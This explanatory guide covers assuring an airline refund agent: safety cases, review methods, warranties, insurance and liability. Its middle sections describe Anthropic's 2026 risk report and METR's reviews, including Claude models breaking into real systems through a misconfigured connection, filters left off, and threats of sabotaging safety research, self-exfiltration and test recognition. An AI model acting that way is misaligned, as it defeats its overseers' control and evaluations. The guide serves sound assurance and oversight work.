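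Approvals given before the change are easy to overlook. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets permission for an order, but while the order waits in a queue, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. A program that checks only whether someone approved the order will still send it. Shajari proposes numbering each state of the agent's authority and attaching the current number to every approval. The last check before the action rejects an approval with an old number, and the agent has to ask again.

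The refund agent needs the same protection because the airline may hold payments for an hour. If the airline cuts the agent's limit from €500 to €100 at half past five, a €400 refund approved at five should not go out at six without a new decision. Shajari tested the design only in simulated trading, where the software rejected outdated orders. Those tests did not show that it would prevent harm in other kinds of work, so the company should include the delayed refund in its own tests.

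Software can reduce the agent's authority automatically, but a person should decide whether to restore it, as they would after an outage. A week without incidents isn't enough reason to restore it, because an agent that can't make payments can't make double payments. The company should find the cause, fix it, repeat the affected tests and start again from the stage those tests support.

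## Assemble the argument and have it reviewed

The manager now has test results, a payment gate, a successful fallback drill and a plan for monitoring. Each supports part of the software company's claim about the refund agent, but nobody has checked whether together they support the whole claim. The usual way to check is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions.

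### How to build a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define what counts as safe enough, and the scope gives the conditions under which the argument holds. A folder of test reports isn't a safety case, because it leaves readers to work out whether the tests are sufficient. The writer has to treat the system as unsafe until the argument shows that it is safe.

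Writers start with a top claim and split it into sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly. Many draw the result as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used scheme, rectangles hold claims, parallelograms hold the reasoning that splits a claim into smaller ones, circles hold evidence and ovals hold assumptions. A reader can quickly spot any claim with no evidence beneath it. For a small case, a table works just as well.

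Suppose the company has finished the tests and the agent has passed them all. The top claim is that release 3 will stay within the airline's limits for six months, under the operating conditions in the company's claim:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor failures occur in at most 5 per cent of requests | 30 errors in 1,000 past requests, an upper limit of about 4 per cent | Future requests resemble past ones | The tests include no requests about the newest route |
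| Serious failures occur in at most 1 in 500 | None in 2,995 ordinary requests, 94 runs of each of six difficult situations, or 450 interrupted refunds | Difficult situations make up 1 request in 50, and interruptions 1 in 500 | A long outage could raise the share of difficult situations to 1 in 10 |
| Severe failures occur in at most 1 in 100,000 | No severe attempt in 1,843 requests; the gate blocked all 736 planted attempts | Every cancellation passes through the gate, and the planted attempts resemble the agent's own | The gate only compares ticket numbers with bookings |
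| Staff can take over when the agent stops | Staff passed the fallback drill | Two people are available, or four in a storm | An outage may also disable the phones |
| These claims stay true for six months | Daily test requests, audits and alarms | The company reports every change | The AI laboratory may change its model unannounced |

The second row contains a mistake that shows up when the evidence is added together. The airline permits 2 serious failures per 1,000 requests. Based on the test results, there could be up to 1 from ordinary requests, 1 from difficult situations and 0.1 from failed recoveries, for a total of 2.1. To meet the limit, the company needs 3,330 ordinary tests without a serious failure instead of 2,995.

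Statistical confidence is also lower for the five limits together than for each one alone. The limits for minor failures, ordinary requests, difficult situations, failed recoveries and severe failures each have up to a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 25 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident in all five, the company would need 99 per cent confidence in each, which takes roughly 50 per cent more tests.

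The manager can find the weakest assumption by supposing each one false in turn and working out what happens to the top claim. If a long outage made 1 request in 10 difficult, serious failures could reach three times their limit. The assumption about planted attempts matters more, because the gate doesn't stop the agent from cancelling a return flight when the passenger is already abroad. If such cancellations made up a tenth of the agent's severe attempts, they could strand two families a month and cost four times the airline's budget for errors.

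The company can close this gap by having the gate send all such cancellations to staff. But there may be other kinds of severe attempt nobody has thought of, so the doubt stays in the case. Someone who doesn't know how the gate works should write a new set of attempts to test it.

### How to judge confidence in a case

Bloomfield and Rushby, who recommend surrounding AI with simpler guards, have also developed a method for judging safety cases. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they argue that no single number can express how much confidence a case deserves.

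Reviewers first check whether the argument is sound, meaning that the evidence supports each of the lowest claims and that the top claim must be true if those claims are. Even if every row of the table is correct, the refund case has a gap because its evidence on severe failures covers only cancellations, and false messages could also strand a family. The company has to add evidence about the agent's messages or narrow the top claim.

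The writers must also search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or might not follow from its evidence. They record each one and how they dealt with it, so that reviewers don't have to repeat that work. Somebody has to decide whether to accept the doubts that remain, and the case should record that decision.

Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities mainly to weigh evidence, by comparing how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true and if it were false. If the gate missed 1 in 200 mismatched tickets, it would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of blocking all 736 planted attempts. A gate that missed none would be certain to block them all. The result is therefore 40 times as likely with the perfect gate, which is strong evidence for that gate over the other. If none of the 736 attempts involved a return flight, however, the result would be equally likely whether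 or not the gate could catch mismatched return flights, so it would be no evidence that the gate can.

The manager can also combine the probabilities of the sub-claims to estimate the probability of the top claim. If the manager were 90 per cent sure of each of the five sub-claims and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be 59 per cent. But the 90 per cent is a guess, and one unannounced change to the model could make several sub-claims false at once. The figure is more useful for deciding which sub-claim needs more work than for deciding whether to switch the agent on.

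Numbers are even harder to justify for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that treats risk as unacceptable if a system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Confirming from experience alone that a system is below this threshold would take about 30 million years without such an event. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues applied Bloomfield and Rushby's method to an argument that a model was too weak to give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to put a number on their confidence, but trying to do so improved the case.

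### Incapable, contained or trustworthy

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument a developer could make that an advanced AI system is safe. The developer could argue that the system couldn't cause the harm at issue even if it tried (inability), that safeguards would contain it (control), or that it would behave well even though it could do harm (trustworthiness). For very advanced systems, the developer could also rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to depend less on inability arguments as models improved.

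The refund agent's case combines these arguments. The agent can't change a payment card because it has no tool to do so, the gate contains its cancellations, and its test record is evidence that it follows the fare rules.

Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability case. Experts set limits on dangerous capabilities, and evaluations show that the model stays below them. The case includes a margin for a year of improvements to prompts and scaffolds, and the developer must write a new case when that margin runs out.

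Such cases have become harder to make. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgement partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic.

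Anthropic had already run into this problem in February, when it argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Its evaluations had become too easy to settle the question, and METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) objected to the survey's size and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that appeared later. By November, METR considered it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

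Safeguards have sometimes not been running, so a developer whose control argument relies on one has to show that it is running everywhere it should be, as well as that it works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four exercises in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. A search of about 141,000 records found three of the incidents but missed the fourth, which Anthropic found later while gathering records for METR. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover the contractor chats for eleven months.

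Trustworthiness arguments face the difficulty that a model may behave well because it recognises a test.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed arguments of this kind. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, and rates the catastrophic risk from misalignment as low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called it "very low, but not fully negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

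The report considers eight routes to catastrophe. In one, a model sabotages safety research, and in another it copies itself out of Anthropic's control. Honest mistakes don't count as misalignment. The argument distinguishes known misalignment from two unknown kinds: pervasive misalignment, which would affect a wide range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. For each of these,

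risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Eight claims then support the overall rating. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), went through them one by one. He accepted several of the conclusions but often found the arguments weak:

| Anthropic's claim | Objection from Mowshowitz |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | The evidence comes from evaluations, which a covertly capable model might recognise |
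| Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Recognising tests may undermine alignment assessments more than Anthropic allows |
| Safeguards are likely to limit catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | Anthropic didn't notice models breaking into real websites until it reviewed old records |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | If nobody has detected the misalignment, nobody is likely to have dealt with it |
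| The eight routes cover the risk well enough | Ruling out eight expected routes doesn't rule out unexpected ones |

The weakest part of the argument is the claim about covert capabilities, abilities to reason or act without leaving signs that overseers would notice. Anthropic's evidence is that its models are bad at disguising their actions and at doing complex reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic concedes that if this claim failed, many of its other claims would fail too.

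The formula can hide that dependence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 10 chance that the models have strong covert capabilities. If they don't, misalignment has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and safeguards miss a tenth of the harm. If they do, misalignment has a probability of 1 in 10 and safeguards miss nine-tenths. Averaging each factor separately and multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of about 0.2 per cent of the full harm. The correct figure is about 0.9 per cent, because the safeguards are worst when misalignment is most likely. Anthropic partly allows for this by calling safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work against unknown pervasive misalignment. It also rated the overall risk as low, although its claims, taken at face value, implied that it was very low.

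### METR's review

METR's best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. By Bloomfield and Rushby's test, evidence gives little support to either conclusion if it would look much the same whether the risk was low or high.

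METR agreed that the risk is low, but its reason makes the agreement less reassuring than it sounds. It found the argument about training and monitoring inadequate, and relied instead on models not yet being able to do enough damage. That may not hold for the next model, whereas a conclusion based on effective training and monitoring would have a better chance of lasting. METR's own tests had also struggled to establish this inability for Mythos 5 in June, so its agreement was a judgement about one set of models at one time.

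The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks before publication. Examples that outside readers could not see, because they were missing from the public version, led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

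Even a reviewer with much more access may be unable to show readers why it reached its conclusions. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The airline should ask for a similar arrangement, in which its reviewer sees the refund agent's failed runs and is allowed to say whether the software company has withheld anything important from the published case.

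### Confirmation bias and paperwork

A safety case can do harm if people trust it without good reason. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that this work had been the best chance to discover the danger from fuel lines close to a very hot pipe. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe. They left 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, yet the work was treated as complete.

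The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the format itself encourages this. People who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe. Buhl and colleagues also cite critics who think safety cases give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review.

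Both dangers exist with AI. A developer that wants to sell a model has a reason to find it safe, and few people will read Anthropic's 186-page report closely. The report includes a review by Claude, which raised a concern about how far training might have taught models to do well on the alignment assessment. The criticism is useful, but a model from the family under assessment isn't an independent reviewer.

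Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. Bloomfield and Rushby answer Leveson directly by making the search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the system, part of writing the case. This works only if someone looks hard, because a writer can fill the list with doubts that are easy to dismiss. Checklists and ordinary risk reports are also prone to the bias, which may be harder to spot without an explicit argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that frontier developers should borrow more from industries with long experience of safety cases, and reworks existing sketches about deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction along those lines.

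There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues found few empirical studies. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but they may overrate a method they have spent years using. Better evidence would be hard to get, because serious accidents are rare and industries often change several safety practices at once. METR's reviews show that an outsider can find real flaws in a written argument, from a miscounted survey answer to an unsupported conclusion, but they don't show that finding these flaws makes an accident less likely.

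The airline can at least test whether its own review works. It could give the reviewer a copy of the refund case with ten planted errors, such as a wrong total or a test of an older release. If the reviewer finds only four, the lack of other complaints is weak evidence that the case is sound. The manager should also ask someone outside the project to write the best argument for keeping the agent switched off, starting with the return flights.

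## Find out who stands behind the guarantee

Even if a reviewer finds no flaw in the safety case, the refund agent may strand a family abroad, and somebody will have to pay for their hotel and new tickets. If the software company has promised to pay, it bears that cost instead of the airline. The family is still stranded, and payment can't undo some of the harm, such as a missed funeral.

A company's promise to pay for failures can be evidence of how often its agent fails, though it doesn't in itself make the agent fail less often. Suppose the company offers $200 for every serious failure. At the permitted rate of 20 a month, it would pay $4,000 a month. If the company knew that its agent failed ten times as often, it would expect to pay $40,000 a month and would probably not make the offer.

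The promise also gives the company a reason to improve the agent. Holding each payment for an hour costs $300 a month and prevents half of the serious failures. A company that pays for failures would save $2,000 a month in payouts, a net gain of $1,700, while one that doesn't pay for them would lose $300.

None of this works if the company has no money to pay with, since a failing start-up can promise anything. The incentive also stops at any cap on payments, because further failures cost the company nothing. And a company that pays for every failure somebody finds has a reason not to look for them. The manager therefore has to ask of any promise what triggers payment, what is excluded and who checks:

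| Form | What triggers payment | Usual exclusions | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | A breach of the few things promised, up to a cap | Accuracy, indirect losses | The customer, by making a claim |
| Service-level agreement | Availability below a stated level | Wrong decisions, maintenance, other companies' outages | Often the supplier's own monitoring |
| Performance warranty | Each failure, or a failure rate above a limit | Use outside the stated conditions | Whoever the contract names |
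| Insurance | A loss or legal claim that the policy covers | Increasingly, losses from generative AI | The insurer, before the sale and after a loss |
| Certification | Nothing, though the certifier can withdraw the certificate | Anything outside its scope | The certifier |
| Legal liability | A judgment or settlement | Kinds of harm the law doesn't compensate | A court or tribunal, if somebody sues |

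### Terms of service and service levels

Software companies promise very little in their standard terms. In its consumer terms of December 2024, OpenAI told users not to rely on its models' output as their only source of truth. It capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

Businesses can negotiate better terms, but a cap of one year's fees is common. If the airline pays the software company $12,000 a month, the cap would be $144,000. If one bad update stranded ten families at a cost of $20,000 each, that would cover only seven of them.

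A service-level agreement usually promises availability, the share of time that a service responds. A promise of 99.9 per cent allows about 44 minutes of downtime a month. If the company's servers were down for four hours in a month, availability would fall to about 99.5 per cent, and the company might owe a credit of 10 per cent of the monthly fee, or $1,200.

Availability has little to do with correctness. When the payment service's confirmations went missing for four hours, the agent kept responding and paid passengers twice. The company would have met its availability target, and the airline would have received nothing towards the $11,200 in duplicate payments. The agreement may also exclude outages at other companies, so if the agent stops working because the AI laboratory's model goes down, the airline may not even get the credit.

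### A warranty on performance

The company needs a definition of failure, a set of operating conditions and a way of counting before it can promise correct decisions. Its claim about release 3 already includes the first two.

The company could promise to pay whenever an agent has more than 20 serious failures in a month. But an agent that averages the permitted 20 a month would exceed that number by chance in about 44 per cent of months, and the company would charge for those extra payouts. If it paid only for 30 or more failures, an agent that averaged 25 a month would trigger no payment in about four months out of five.

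A payment for each failure avoids this problem because it needs no threshold. The company would probably add about $4,000 a month to its price, so the airline wouldn't save money on average, but it would get steadier costs and a supplier with a reason to fix the agent.

The contract also has to specify how to count failures. If only the failures that passengers report are counted, the company pays nothing when a passenger believes a wrongful refusal. The airline should instead count failures itself, using a program that compares payments with bookings and a person who reads the refusals. An outside expert whom both sides accept can settle disputes.

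The airline should accept an exclusion for changes it makes itself, such as a new fare rule it hasn't told the software company about. It shouldn't accept one for changes to the AI laboratory's model, because only the software company has a contract with the laboratory.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurers used to cover many AI failures without mentioning AI. As the law firm Fenwick explains, a cyber policy could pay for a data breach that involved an AI system, and a technology company's errors policy could pay for faulty software. Insurers now mention AI explicitly, more often to exclude it than to cover it.

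In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the definition of generative AI, which includes any machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". The refund agent fits this definition because it writes to passengers.

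Even so, this exclusion would make little difference to the airline, because general liability policies mostly cover injury and property damage and wouldn't normally pay for a duplicate refund. The exclusion matters more to a warehouse where an agent directs forklifts. The manager should look instead at the airline's cyber policy and the software company's errors policy, and check both for AI exclusions.

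It isn't clear how many policies now have such exclusions. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO wording, said he saw strong interest but didn't know how many insurers had adopted it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal (2026) that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

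Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for legal claims that arise when an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. The policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 to 85 per cent, but not for a single mistake. Such a policy would protect the airline if an update made the refund agent much worse, but it might pay nothing if the agent stranded a family while still being right 97 per cent of the time.

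### The premium worth paying

Suppose an insurer offers to cover every severe failure in full. At the permitted rate of 1 in 100,000, the airline expects 1.2 severe failures a year, which cost $24,000. Without insurance, it also has to keep money available for a bad year, and that money could earn a return elsewhere. The most it should pay for cover is therefore

expected loss + cost of capital × (loss in a bad year − expected loss)

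A bad year here is one so costly that at most 1 year in 100 is worse. If severe failures are independent, a bad year has four of them, with a total loss of $80,000. To cover that, the airline has to keep $56,000 available beyond the expected loss of $24,000. If capital costs 10 per cent a year, keeping the $56,000 available costs $5,600 a year, so cover is worth buying at up to $29,600 a year.

An insurer with 100 such airlines as customers can do it for less. It expects 120 severe failures a year and 146 in a bad year. The extra 26 would cost $520,000, or $5,200 per airline, and keeping that money available costs $520 per airline. If selling the policy and handling claims costs another $3,000 per airline, the insurer can charge each airline about $27,500, and both sides gain.

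The result changes if failures come in groups. Suppose that about once in eight years, a misread rule strands ten families in a single day, and that severe failures never happen otherwise. The expected loss is still $24,000 a year, but a bad year now costs $200,000:

| How severe failures happen | Most the airline should pay per year | Least the insurer can charge per year |
|---|---|---|
| Singly and independently | $29,600 | $27,500 |
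| Ten at a time, at different times for each airline | $41,600 | $28,800 |
| Ten at a time, at all 100 airlines at once | $41,600 | $44,600 |

Cover is most worth buying in the second case, because a bad year would hurt one airline badly but the insurer can spread the cost over many. The third case could arise if all the airlines use the same AI model and an update makes it misread a rule for all of them. The insurer would then owe $20 million at once, so it would have to hold as much money for each airline as the airline would hold for itself. Pooling would save nothing, and the insurer's $3,000 in costs would make the policy a bad deal.

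An insurer that fears the third case may cap its payout for failures that share a cause. The manager should find out whether the policy would count ten stranded families as ten losses or one, since the limit on a single loss might cover only a few of them.

These premiums also assume that everyone accepts the rate of 1 in 100,000. After six months without a severe failure, the upper confidence limit is still 1 in 20,000. An insurer pricing from that limit would expect $120,000 a year in claims. Good evidence that the payment gate works could therefore save the airline more than any negotiation over the policy.

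Full cover gives the airline less reason to prevent failures. Insurers usually respond by making the policyholder pay the first part of each loss, or by requiring precautions. A requirement to send risky cancellations to staff would help passengers more than the payment would.

### Certificates and vehicle approvals

A certificate is an outside body's statement that a product or an organisation meets a standard. The manager should check which one it covers. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, so a software company can be certified without anyone having tested whether its refund agent pays the right person. The applicant usually pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient.

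Road vehicles face stricter rules. In the European Union, Japan and South Korea, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, while manufacturers in the United States and Canada certify their own vehicles. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules on automated driving for both systems. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes the main requirement, a safety case showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must also report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year.

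The rules contain few numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft for self-certifying countries set no quantitative performance requirements. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both sets of rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. An approval will therefore mean that an authority found the manufacturer's safety case convincing, so the approval's value depends on how thoroughly the authority reviewed that case.

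As of early December 2026, the rules don't yet bind anyone. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that they would take effect in about a month. But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185, the version for countries that require approval. It will enter into force around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The other version, Global Technical Regulation 26, is a template that each country must write into its own law.

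Under both versions, a vehicle that needs a person to take over and gets no response must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", which AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes as a safe and controlled state. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summaries, working papers that the UK submitted in autumn 2026 list open questions about how to define this condition and what must happen afterwards. One paper suggests possible new requirements for vehicles that expect remote help and don't get it, as happened to Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

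The European Union already has binding rules for fully automated vehicles. The original text of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a vehicle to detect its own faults and judge whether it can still drive. If it can't, it must warn the people around it and reach the minimal risk condition by stopping in the safest possible place. It may set off again only after a self-check or an operator has confirmed that the cause is gone.

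Another of the UK papers considers approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. One audit could then serve many vehicles, but suppliers might withhold information, and it could be unclear who is legally responsible. The airline would have a similar problem with a certificate for the AI laboratory's model, which wouldn't cover the software company's instructions, tools or payment gate. Most of the refund agent's safety depends on those.

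### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this, but Article 15 doesn't require them to. It also sets no acceptable failure rate.

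Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law has been in force since 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products as safety components.

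The refund agent would probably not be high-risk even then, because the list of stand-alone systems covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. For most systems on that list, the provider will assess its own compliance. A breach can lead to a fine, but the money goes to the state, not to the people harmed. The airline can still put a similar requirement in its contract by making the software company declare the agent's accuracy and how it was tested, so that a false figure would give the airline grounds for a claim.

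### Liability to passengers

A person harmed by software may have a claim against its maker even without a contract between them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The maker can't exclude this liability in its contract terms.

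The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, and businesses can't claim under it. A passenger who never received a refund would have no claim, and neither would the airline after a double payment. A stranded family could claim only if the agent's error also caused harm the directive covers, such as an injury.

Passengers are more likely to claim against the airline. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It linked to a page on Air Canada's website that ruled out applying after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied within a week and was refused.

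In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. That claim requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement made negligently, and a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

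The decision has limited value as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it came from a tribunal rather than a court, and it concerned a small claim in British Columbia. It also leaves open whether a well-written disclaimer would have protected the airline. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so that defence failed for lack of proof.

The case depended partly on whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The refund agent's test results and audits could help its airline show such care, but they could also count against it. If the safety case recorded that the gate doesn't stop wrongful cancellations of return flights, and the airline switched the agent on without fixing this, a stranded family's lawyer would have a strong argument that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care.

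Liability gives the airline only a weak reason to prevent small losses, because few people sue over them. If 1 in 50 wrongly refused passengers made a claim, and each claim cost the airline $800, the airline would pay an average of $16 for each wrongful refusal, while the passenger loses $200.

After paying a passenger, the airline can recover from the software company only what their contract allows. If an update stranded ten families at each of 100 airlines, the company would owe up to $14.4 million, even with each airline's claim capped at $144,000. That could bankrupt the company, leaving it unable to pay the airlines' claims. Before relying on the warranty, the manager should ask for the company's accounts and for proof of insurance that would still pay the airline if the company failed.
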